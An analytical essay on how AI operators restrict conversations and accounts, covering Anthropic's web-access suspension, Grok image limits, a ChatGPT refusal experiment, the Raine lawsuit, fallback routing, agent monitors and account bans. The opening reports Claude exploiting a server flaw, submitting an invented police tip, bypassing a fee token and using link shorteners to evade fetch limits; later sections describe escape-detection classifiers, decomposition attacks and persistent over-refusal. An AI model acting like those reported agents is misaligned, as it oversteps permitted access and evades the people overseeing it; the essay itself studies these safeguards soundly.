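The cases that led to the October suspension were milder but more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*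 (2026) reports that the form was an invented tip to the police. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form-filling, and live access stays off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

Restricting only cybersecurity tests would not have prevented these cases, because the danger came from the live connection rather than the subject of the test. That is a good reason to close that one channel across all evaluations. Anthropic could have tried a narrower restriction, such as letting Claude read live pages but not submit forms. In the link-shortening cases, however, Claude had already evaded a limit on what it could fetch, which counts against that option.

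The suspension caused little disruption, which weakens the objection that it was out of proportion. Customers kept their access, and the main drawback for Anthropic was presumably that tests on stored or simulated pages are less realistic. The objection rests on evidence that the harm was limited. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, and its earlier search of about 481 million transcripts (records of model runs) had found the four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

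Leakage is the greater concern. Some of the behaviour Anthropic reported occurred in its staff's everyday use of Claude, which a suspension of evaluations doesn't cover. The July incidents happened in tests that should already have been offline, so a rule against internet access helps only if the network enforces it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

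### The limits on Grok's images

X placed two restrictions on Grok's images in January 2026. The first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which was a poor fit for the risk. Paying for a subscription doesn't show that a user has good intentions, so subscribers could still make sexualised pictures, while everyone else lost harmless uses such as drawing a mountain.

The second rule, which blocked editing images of real people in revealing clothing, fit the risk better. A sexualised picture harms the person in it no matter who requests it, so X didn't need to identify malicious users, and people could still edit pictures of landscapes or pets. But the rule could stop a swimwear shop from editing its catalogue photos, and it doesn't cover degrading pictures of fully dressed people. It would also have to cover the separate Grok app, which the subscriber rule had missed.

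X could instead have switched off all image editing until it had a filter ready. Suppose users request 1,000,000 edits a day, and 10,000 of them sexualise real people. Without a filter, switching off editing blocks 99 harmless edits for each harmful one. Once a filter catches 90% of the harmful requests, switching off editing prevents only another 1,000 harmful pictures, and blocks 990 harmless edits for each. Given the harm these pictures do to the people in them, some of whom were children, a short and complete suspension seems justified before a filter exists, but is harder to defend afterwards.

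### The Violation State experiment

ChatGPT appears to have restricted image output in a way that OpenAI may not have intended. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 sessions by hand on ChatGPT's website on 14 November 2025, when the system identified itself as GPT-5.1.

In 30 of the sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. After ChatGPT refused, he asked for a clean recreation of the room, which it also refused. He then made five harmless requests, always in the same order. The ten control sessions began directly with those five requests.

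| Request | Refused after the watermark request | Refused in control sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a modern kitchen | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Picture of a bedroom | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern | 28 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Picture of a coffee cup | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| All image requests | 116 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Code for a mortgage calculator | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

Every session with the watermark request had at least three refusals and no control session had any, a difference that chance can't explain. The refusals continued after ChatGPT's temporary usage limits interrupted a session and then cleared, but starting a new conversation restored image generation. In 13 of the 30 sessions, ChatGPT attributed the block to earlier requests.

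The cause is unknown. DeVilling suggests that the system may set a flag for the rest of the session, or that the image filter may read the whole conversation and misjudge new requests because of the earlier one. The four pictures that got through fit the second explanation somewhat better, because a simple flag should have blocked them all. ChatGPT's own comments are weak evidence, since a model may have no access to how the filter works. The control sessions also contained no photograph, so the watermarked picture itself, rather than the earlier violation, may have caused the refusals. Uploading the same photograph and asking a permitted question about it would have been a better control.

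One person ran all the sessions and classified the results, using a single interface. The pictures always came in the same order, so the coffee cup's 100% refusal rate may be due to its coming last. The timing data are the least reliable part. DeVilling reports that refusals did not become rarer over about ten minutes, but the refusals in his three time bands add up to 117 instead of 116. The bands also cover all 120 requests, although he did not systematically record times in the first 20 sessions. He left tests of other models to future work, and OpenAI has released several newer models since, so ChatGPT may no longer behave this way.

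If the effect was as DeVilling describes, the restriction was both too broad and too narrow. The risk concerned one photograph, so refusing to edit or recreate it would have been enough. Operators could use his sequence of harmless requests to check their own products for the same fault. The block on images also did little to stop anyone determined to remove the watermark, because they could open a new conversation and try again. DeVilling did this 30 times and saw no warning or extra scrutiny of his account.

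## Restricting the rest of a session

In DeVilling's experiment, ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark and then kept refusing harmless image requests until he opened a new conversation. Restricting the rest of a conversation makes sense only if the danger comes from the conversation as a whole, so that the next message may be dangerous even if it looks innocent.

### Evidence that builds up over a session

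Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to hurt his former wife. Twenty messages later, he asks what time her office building closes. A classifier that reads only the latest message can't distinguish this from an ordinary question about closing times. The operator can recognise the danger only by connecting the question to the threat, and the threat makes his later questions suspect too.

Sometimes a risk becomes visible only over several messages. A user can move from the history of a poison to its chemistry and then to its preparation, with each question looking like an ordinary follow-up. Someone in distress may begin by mentioning bad sleep and, hours later, write that nobody would miss them. An AI agent told to free some disk space can drift in the same way, deleting temporary files, then old logs, then the backups.

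Weak signals can add up to strong evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that is the starting probability for one user, and each gloomy message is three times as likely to come from a person in that group as from anyone else, then each message triples the odds that the user belongs to the group. The probability rises to 0.45% after one message, 27% after five and 91% after eight. A classifier that judged each message separately would estimate 0.45% every time.

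This calculation treats the messages as independent evidence, which they seldom are. A novelist writing about a suicidal character might send the same eight messages, and a ninth would add almost no evidence of risk. An operator should therefore give more weight to a change in the conversation, such as a shift from the character's feelings to the user's own, than to another message on the same theme.

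The model's own safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) attributes such failures to an opening that brings the model close to the point where it would refuse, and to the model's tendency to build on its own earlier answers. A slightly risky answer becomes part of the text the model reads next, and a riskier answer then fits with that text. Refusals can fail this way even if every prompt looks harmless.

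### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

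No court has found these allegations true, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The two accounts don't conflict on scope. Suggesting help affects one response, so ChatGPT could have done it 100 times without changing anything about the rest of a conversation.

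If the parents' figures are right, a better threshold for single messages would not have been enough. A 90% threshold would have picked out only 23 of the 377 messages, or 6%. The last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, although the earlier conversations made its meaning plain. The rising weekly count was a much clearer warning than most of the individual scores, but it built up over months of separate chats, so a monitor that started afresh with each conversation would have missed part of it.

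Edelson PC also argues that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model he used, in a way that hid the problem. The lawyers read a later OpenAI report as showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. The multi-turn tests may also have contained harder questions, so length alone may not explain the drop.

### What OpenAI changed

On 26 August 2025, the day the parents first filed suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages offers an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI added that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so they let through content they should have blocked. The statement didn't mention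 any specific case. It supports the parents' claim that long conversations weaken the safeguards, but it isn't evidence that this caused their son's death.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer on the context before answering, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late September, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message and that any switch was temporary.

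In this design, the router can consider the whole conversation but restricts only one reply, so a mistake affects only that reply and the user's chosen model can return afterward. However, if someone in distress follows an alarming message with a neutral question, the original model may answer it without connecting it to the earlier message.

Some paying users still objected to the routing. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose their own model. Turley had said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but that doesn't help a user who doesn't know that anything changed. A visible notice would have addressed much of this complaint without weakening the protection.

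By October 2025, routing was in place and OpenAI had updated its default model. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave the intended kind of response 91% of the time in a separate test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI defined the intended response and graded the test automatically. Clinicians who rated responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score is a better measure of agreement with OpenAI's policy than of good care.

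Another change addressed risks that emerge across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the full set of updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could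 make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later conversation. But in ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

### A fallback that outlasts its trigger

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 and Anthropic falls back to a weaker model to answer it, that model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If a student asks Opus 5.5 one toxicology question during a long statistics session, the weaker model may also answer all the remaining statistics questions.

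In the earlier example, a harmless user lost 0.1 units from a single weaker answer. If the weaker model also answers the next 50 requests, the user loses 5.1 units in total. Extending the restriction this way adds 5 units of loss, but it adds protection only if those 50 requests include dangerous ones that the classifier would have missed.

One reason to stay on the weaker model is to save money. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature called sticky routing. If the developer has enabled fallback, later requests in the same conversation go directly to the replacement model for about an hour after a fallback. Each new request includes the earlier conversation, so the stronger model would probably be blocked every time, and the developer might pay for each failed attempt. To route these requests, Anthropic stores a coded fingerprint of the conversation and the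 name of the model that answered, but not the messages themselves.

Claude Code limits other kinds of model switching more narrowly. When a model is overloaded, the replacement serves only the current turn. If a classifier flags a request from a subagent (a helper that works on part of a task), Anthropic by default reruns that request on a weaker model and leaves the main session's model unchanged. In ordinary chats, an operator could similarly return to the stronger model as soon as the conversation changes subject.

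As with Fable 5, a user who switches back may trigger another fallback unless they edit the old request or open a new chat without it. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they can edit the flagged message before a weaker model takes over. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* requires developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or to clear the whole history, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

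A new session doesn't help if the trigger is sent again automatically, as Famulare suspected was happening with his server's name. The project notes and file status that Claude Code sends with the first request can also trigger the fallback again. Anthropic suggests starting in a "safe mode" to find the cause. Safe mode leaves out the notes and other customisations but still sends folder names, so a researcher whose folder is named after a virus could get the same fallback in every new session.

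A user with a harmful purpose can reset a conversation as easily as anyone else. If he began by saying that he wanted to break into his neighbour's network, he can delete that sentence and ask the technical question again, and the edited conversation will no longer contain the best evidence against him. No such evidence is lost when the deleted text was a harmless phrase that the classifier misread.

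To prevent this, an operator has to keep some evidence outside the conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries do this for self-harm and harm to others, and the company may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It seems better to carry over only clear statements of serious harmful intent and discard other flags when the conversation is reset, because if every flag were kept, a single misread phrase would affect every new chat.

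### Ending the conversation

The most severe restriction on a session is to end it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) limits this to cases where the user has persisted after several attempts to redirect the conversation and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or where the user has asked Claude to end the chat.

The user can still edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them. An abusive user can also use it to return to a point just before the conversation ended.

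Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raine family is calling in its lawsuit for OpenAI to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up. The family's lawyers also criticise a May 2024 instruction that, they allege, required ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide.

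Ending such a conversation would prevent ChatGPT from supplying any more dangerous details in it. The family alleges that ChatGPT supplied more while the conversation stayed open. But closing it could leave someone alone in a crisis. An automatic rule would also cut off a nurse with a clinical question and a person grieving for a friend. Someone determined to get an answer could open a new chat and hide the reason for asking.

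A restriction on the subject would fit the risk better. Once a user has shown signs of suicidal intent, the assistant could withhold details about methods for the rest of the session, however the user phrased the request, while continuing to talk with them and direct them to help. The model would have to maintain this restriction over hundreds of messages, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in conversations that long. OpenAI's published tests can't show which approach saves more lives, because they evaluate ChatGPT's responses and not what happens to users.

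### Pausing an agent's task

When an agent goes beyond its task, the user may have done nothing wrong and is often the person at risk. For its Astra models, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions in serious matters, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Unlike auto-review, which judges single actions before they run, this monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the whole conversation.

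OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that after a pause in ChatGPT or Codex, users can open the findings, compare them with what they wanted the agent to do, and let it continue if that option is available. The monitor stays on and can pause the task again. OpenAI advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate.

Asking the user makes sense here because the question is whether the agent did what the user wanted. It would be useless against a malicious user, who would approve the harmful work. Even honest users may approve too readily if the pauses become frequent, as happened with Claude Code's permission requests.

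Developers who call the model from their own programs through the API cannot choose to continue after the system stops a request. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes which requests the system can stop.

| Where the agent runs | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | The task usually pauses, and the user may be able to continue after reviewing the findings |
| Some cases, such as on mobile or with zero data retention | The chat ends without a detailed explanation, and the user can't resume it |
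| Responses API, when OpenAI can link the requests | OpenAI blocks further requests, and there is no general way to resume |
| Responses API, when it can't link them | The developer can receive an alert, but the task continues |
| Chat Completions API | This monitor doesn't cover the task, though other safety checks do |

The two Responses API rows differ because an operator can stop the rest of a session only if it can recognise the next request as part of that session. OpenAI can do this if the developer keeps a continuous connection open, carries the model's saved reasoning forward or uses OpenAI's method of compressing a long history. If the developer's program resends the history with each request and does none of these, OpenAI can raise an alert but does not automatically stop the conversation.

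A flag does not establish that the agent or the user did anything wrong, and stopping a legitimate task can waste work and cause delays. If a ten-hour task has a 1% chance of a mistaken stop in each hour, the chance of at least one such stop is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A stop halfway through wastes five hours of work if nothing has been saved, but only about 15 minutes on average if the agent saves its progress every half hour. Even with saved progress, a task that stops at midnight may wait until someone reviews it in the morning.

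Stopping an agent partway through a task can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each original after copying it. If the monitor stops it after 6,000, neither database is complete, and staff may be unable to find a customer's order. OpenAI warns that a stop does not undo earlier actions, and that a harmful action may already be complete when the monitor reacts. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. OpenAI tells developers to halt any further actions themselves, keep the records, avoid automatic retries and have a person check what the agent has already changed.

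How quickly an operator stops an agent should depend on whether the agent's next step would do more harm than leaving the task half-finished. If an agent is sending private files to a stranger, the operator should stop it immediately. In the database example, if the concern is only that the agent has chosen the wrong folder for its reports, the operator could let it finish the current batch of records first. This requires whoever designs the task to mark safe stopping points in advance.

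Users can reduce the damage from a mistaken stop by storing their progress outside the session. In *Mitigating chat failures in AI code development*, Carlsmith, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how Claude ended a long session with a message that his request appeared to violate the usage policy. He was turning one of his programs, a simulation of a massive object's gravity tearing apart a cluster of particles, into a web page. He had kept a journal that listed each milestone, the tests it had passed and instructions for a fresh session. A new chat picked up the work from that file in one turn and finished it in six more. He had also made testing, uploading and committing each change separately approved steps, so that a stop between steps would leave nothing half-done.

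## Restricting an account

DeVilling could start over after every refusal because ChatGPT's restriction ended with the session. An account lasts longer than a session, so an operator that restricts the account can use evidence from months of conversations, and the restriction still applies when the user opens a new chat. The restriction can also affect everything else the person uses the service for, such as tax questions or holiday plans.

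### Harm spread across sessions

Some projects look dangerous only when the operator considers several sessions together. A programmer might ask on Monday for code that finds every document on a computer, on Wednesday for code that encrypts files, and on Friday for a firm letter demanding payment. Backup software uses the first two, and a small business might need the third. Together they could be parts of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

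An account-level monitor can use the fact that few people make all three requests. Suppose that in a given week, 5% of 1,000,000 programmers ask about finding files, 2% about encryption and 1% about demanding payment. If the requests were unrelated, only about 10 people would make all three (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01). A monitor that could flag only single requests would have to flag at least 10,000 people to catch an attacker who makes all three. In practice the requests are sometimes related. A firm that trains office staff with imitation attacks might make all three every week, and the account-level monitor would flag it just as it would flag a criminal.

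OpenAI's threat modelling gives another reason to look at the whole account. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company concluded that severe cyber risk is "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns" rather than single actions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimated that meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and expected that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated troubleshooting. The company is therefore less worried about one dangerous answer slipping through than about a user who keeps coming back.

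Long projects also give a monitor more chances to detect misuse. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, spread evenly over ten sessions, and each request has a 5% chance of raising a flag. The operator acts only after two flags. If it counts flags separately in each session, it has about a 20% chance of acting during the project. If it counts them across the whole account, the chance is 72%. The classifier is equally weak in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from keeping the count between sessions. But harmless users' false flags add up in the same way, so a biologist can look like an attacker after a week of ordinary work.

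In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLM Agents with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) split harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts. These attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small monitoring model that judged each part together with the earlier ones had a 93% defence success rate. But the monitor received the parts as one sequence, while a real account can contain thousands of unrelated requests over many months, so an operator should expect a lower rate.

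Companies' threat reports show that investigators find such projects, sometimes with evidence from outside the conversations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes bans on accounts used to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. These reports cover only the cases investigators found, so they can't show how much a longer memory improves detection overall. A monitor that combines history only within one account will also miss work divided among several accounts.

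Reading everyone's full history would be expensive and intrusive. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives its monitors more context on users it already considers high-risk. This limits the intrusion on everyone else, but a user who carefully splits up a harmful project may never be flagged for closer review. An operator could catch some of these cases by also running the wider check on a small random sample of ordinary accounts.

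### The range of account measures

When a GPT-5.6 account reaches a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, it may go through a deeper automated review, and in certain cases a person examines it. OpenAI may act even against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. Its examples include repeated attempts at exploit chaining, or combining several software flaws into one attack.

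The measures OpenAI lists differ greatly in how much they restrict harmless users and in what harmful users can still do.

| Measure | What a harmless user loses | What a harmful user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Additional monitoring | Some privacy, and sometimes speed | Whatever the monitors miss |
| Stricter blocking | More borderline answers | Whatever the stricter filter permits |
| No advanced cyber or biology capability | Specialist help in that field | Misuse in other fields, or with weaker help |
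| Suspension | The whole service for a time | Use another account |
| Ban | The whole service, unless an appeal succeeds | Use another account |

OpenAI can also prompt the user to apply for verified access. It does not commit to trying the measures in order, and the thresholds vary between products. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

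The third measure often fits the evidence best. Flags about software exploits are a reason to doubt what someone will do with exploits, but little reason to take away help with a tax return. Similarly, a person whose only suspicious interest is a virus probably can't do much harm with a spreadsheet. Suspension is easier to justify when the operator has evidence of a harmful purpose that could be pursued in many fields, such as fraud, because a fraudster who loses access to one capability can turn to another.

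### Extra checks on every request

When an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may apply extra checks to everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, even a question about a birthday cake. OpenAI designed the checks to apply across ChatGPT and Codex, so a programmer's work in Codex can slow down replies in ChatGPT.

Covering both products makes sense because someone with a harmful purpose could otherwise move from one to the other. Checking harmless requests, such as the one about a birthday cake, is harder to defend. One plausible reason for doing so is that the ordinary system examines a request closely only if a fast classifier first recognises its subject. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set that classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to 10% could go unexamined. Checking every request from a suspicious account would close that gap because the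 operator would not have to identify the subject first.

New risky activity can extend the checks, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration for them. They could last much longer for a specialist than for a casual user. Suppose the checks end after seven consecutive days without a risky-looking request. They would end in a week for a user who never sends another, but a biologist whose work triggers the classifier on 30% of days would wait about 37 days on average, and could soon trigger them again. A rule based on the share of flagged requests, or on whether those requests concern anything new, would be fairer to someone who asks about the same virus every week.

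Users who retry a request on the faster model, Luna, avoid this extra check, but the ordinary two-stage monitor still applies. Retrying lets a programmer with a simple question accept a weaker answer and keep working.

OpenAI tells users that the notice alone does not mean it has found a violation. This is the right message because a few flags are weak evidence of one. Users can report a mistake by clicking thumbs-down on a response, but doing so does not immediately remove the checks.

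### A model that refuses more for some accounts

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from higher-risk accounts, so the stricter boundary is part of the model. For example, if two people ask how to test a company's login page for weaknesses, the model might give an ordinary user a detailed plan and a higher-risk user only general advice on fixing the page.

This restriction covers fewer subjects than the extra checks but is harsher where it applies. A higher-risk user who asks for a cake recipe should notice no change, but a security tester may lose answers that the job depends on. If ordinary security work caused the flags, the restriction applies to the same kind of requests that were mistakenly flagged. However, the restriction withholds more of the help a determined attacker wants, while extra checks would do little to stop an attacker whose requests could pass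 them.

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Because this compares two models, it doesn't show how much the stricter boundary adds for higher-risk accounts. A useful test would give Astra the same borderline requests with and without the stricter boundary, then count how many dangerous answers and how many harmless ones the stricter boundary blocks.

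When a model is trained to refuse requests from flagged accounts, users may be unable to tell these refusals from any others. Unless the operator explains that the account is flagged, a user may keep rephrasing a request that the model would have answered for a colleague. An automated monitor can then classify the rephrasing as an attempt to get around the safeguards.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

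In February 2026, a mistaken account restriction interrupted ordinary programming work. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The model's safeguards could send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and OpenAI recorded strikes against each account. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned developers and security professionals that the safeguards might affect them while OpenAI adjusted its classifiers.

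On 12 February, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on the program's logs, and the entry posted in *Ask HN* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 was answering, but not why. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a member quoted the company's instructions for rerouted users, who could verify their identity to get the newer model back. OpenAI also planned to add notices to Codex to tell users about the switch.

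A bug that mistakenly flagged some people for cyber abuse appears to have been part of the cause, and OpenAI then seems to have fixed it. The user who had posted the log later reported that the rerouting had returned, even after identity verification.

Verifying identity was a poor remedy for this mistake because checking a passport doesn't correct a faulty flag. It can help when an operator can't tell a defender from an attacker, but that wasn't the problem with these users. The losses could also add up quickly. If a weaker answer is a tenth less useful to a harmless user, as in the earlier example of fallback, a programmer who sends 1,000 requests a week loses the equivalent of 100 useful answers a week without knowing that anything has changed.

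Even when the monitor worked as intended, its flags were a weak basis for strikes. OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult cases, including earlier jailbreaks and borderline dual-use work:

| What the monitor judged | Dangerous cases caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three quarters of the flagged responses were therefore false positives. OpenAI chose this balance to miss fewer dangerous cases. The error rates in everyday traffic would differ, but many security programmers do borderline work all day. If an account had three flagged responses from a set like this one, and the errors were independent, all three flags would be wrong 44% of the time (0.759³). The true figure could be higher, because errors in flagging the same person's work tend to share a cause. An operator can reasonably withhold an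 answer on evidence this weak, but needs stronger evidence before restricting the person. OpenAI put flagged sessions through deeper automated analysis, and people reviewed certain high-risk cases.

Users continued to complain after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide on Vaughan's blog, explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user gained verified access or the restriction lapsed. It cites an April report from a user who was flagged during routine work on a program's visual interface. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists further complaints that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after users logged out. At times, some of the same accounts couldn't reach the verification process.

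These complaints come from people who believe they did nothing wrong, and the complaints can't show how common mistakes are. Some users blame particular words, such as "token" or "secrets", but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the classifier to confirm this. Still, the account-level scope explains why unrelated sessions are affected. Opening a new chat can't clear a flag attached to the account, whether the flag is right or wrong.

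OpenAI's later design for GPT-5.6 is better in one important way, because users see a message about the extra check and can choose the faster model themselves. OpenAI also promises that Codex will not switch models silently through this control.

### Bans for reverse engineering

In a second wave of mistakes in October 2026, some users lost their accounts after using AI to reverse engineer their own devices, which means taking a finished product apart to work out how it functions. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarised an investigation by 404 Media, reported that OpenAI accused some people who did this with Codex of "cyber abuse" and either warned them or closed their accounts. One of them had been studying Samsung smart televisions.

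The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer described the blocks as "mostly accidental", said a fix was coming and confirmed that OpenAI allows reverse engineering with Codex. The people affected had therefore lost access over an activity the rules allowed.

Claude Code users encountered safety checks during similar work, but the reported bans all involved Codex. If a company mistakes a harmless request for an attack and refuses it, the user can do that job by hand and still use the assistant for everything else. Banning the account over the same mistake also prevents the user from using the assistant on unrelated projects.

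Complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest that enforcement affects a wide range of work, though each gives only the user's side. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user describes working only on the layout and editing of web pages. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* comes from a developer who was building a tool to export account records between a company's own systems. A classifier could plausibly confuse the second job with data theft, because a thief would also want code that copies every customer's record.

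Some account restrictions don't look like safety measures. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that its abuse and fraud systems had incorrectly limited certain Codex accounts, which made their usage allowance run out faster than expected. The company said the impact appeared to be limited. An affected user would naturally suspect a billing error or a large task, and might never consider that a safety system had made a mistake.

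### Accounts treated as belonging to teenagers

An operator can also restrict an account because of who the user seems to be, without any suspicion of misuse. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is and when its owner is usually active. If the system isn't confident, OpenAI applies its settings for teenagers, so some adults will get them too.

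OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that under these settings ChatGPT won't take part in romantic role-play and applies stricter limits to subjects such as sex, graphic violence, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions. Most of the service, including help with work, remains available.

For most adults this is a small loss, so it is reasonable to accept a fairly high error rate to protect children. The loss is larger for a novelist writing a violent scene or a nurse who wants frank information about eating disorders. On a service with 100 million adult users, even a 1% error rate would put a million of them in the wrong group. They can correct the mistake by proving their age, but that means handing over a selfie or an identity document.

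If OpenAI required more confidence before applying the teenage settings, fewer adults would get them by mistake, but more teenagers would get the adult ones. An operator could reduce the harm from both mistakes by treating each topic separately. It might apply the strictest limits to sexual role-play even when it is quite unsure of someone's age, but require stronger evidence before limiting health information.

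### The father who lost his Google account

The best-known mistaken account ban predates today's chatbots. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor to examine before a video appointment. The photographs went automatically to his Google storage. Google's systems flagged them as child sexual abuse material, and the company disabled his account and reported him.

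He lost years of email and family photographs. He also lost his phone number because Google provided his mobile service. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had tried to reach him, but his phone and email no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after he had the police report.

The suspected offence was extremely serious, so Google had good reason to isolate the images and report the case quickly rather than wait for more such pictures. It is less clear why the restriction had to extend to his phone number, which he needed to clear his name. When one account covers many services, the operator can stop someone from uploading or sharing pictures while leaving email readable, at least until a person has investigated.

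Mistaken bans by AI companies do more harm as people store more in their accounts. When chatbots were mainly a novelty, a banned user only had to find another one, but a person who keeps medical notes, business records and half-finished programs in the same account loses much more. Letting suspended users download their own data would reduce that loss. If the operator withheld the dangerous material, the download would give a harmful user little further help.

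### People who come back

Banning an account keeps a person out only if they can't easily get another account. A user acting alone may need only a new email address to return. Organised groups can treat accounts as disposable.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so closing a typical one would have stopped about 0.004% of the traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

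With this many accounts, an operator has to find what they share, such as payment details or internet addresses, and act on the whole group. But harmless people share these things too. Students at one university may connect from the same address, so the operator still needs some evidence against each account in the group.

AI accounts are also bought and sold. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes sellers who connect their customers to models from several companies, which reduces the disruption when one company closes an account. Okta sells identity-verification software, so it benefits if others take the problem seriously, but its description fits what Anthropic found.

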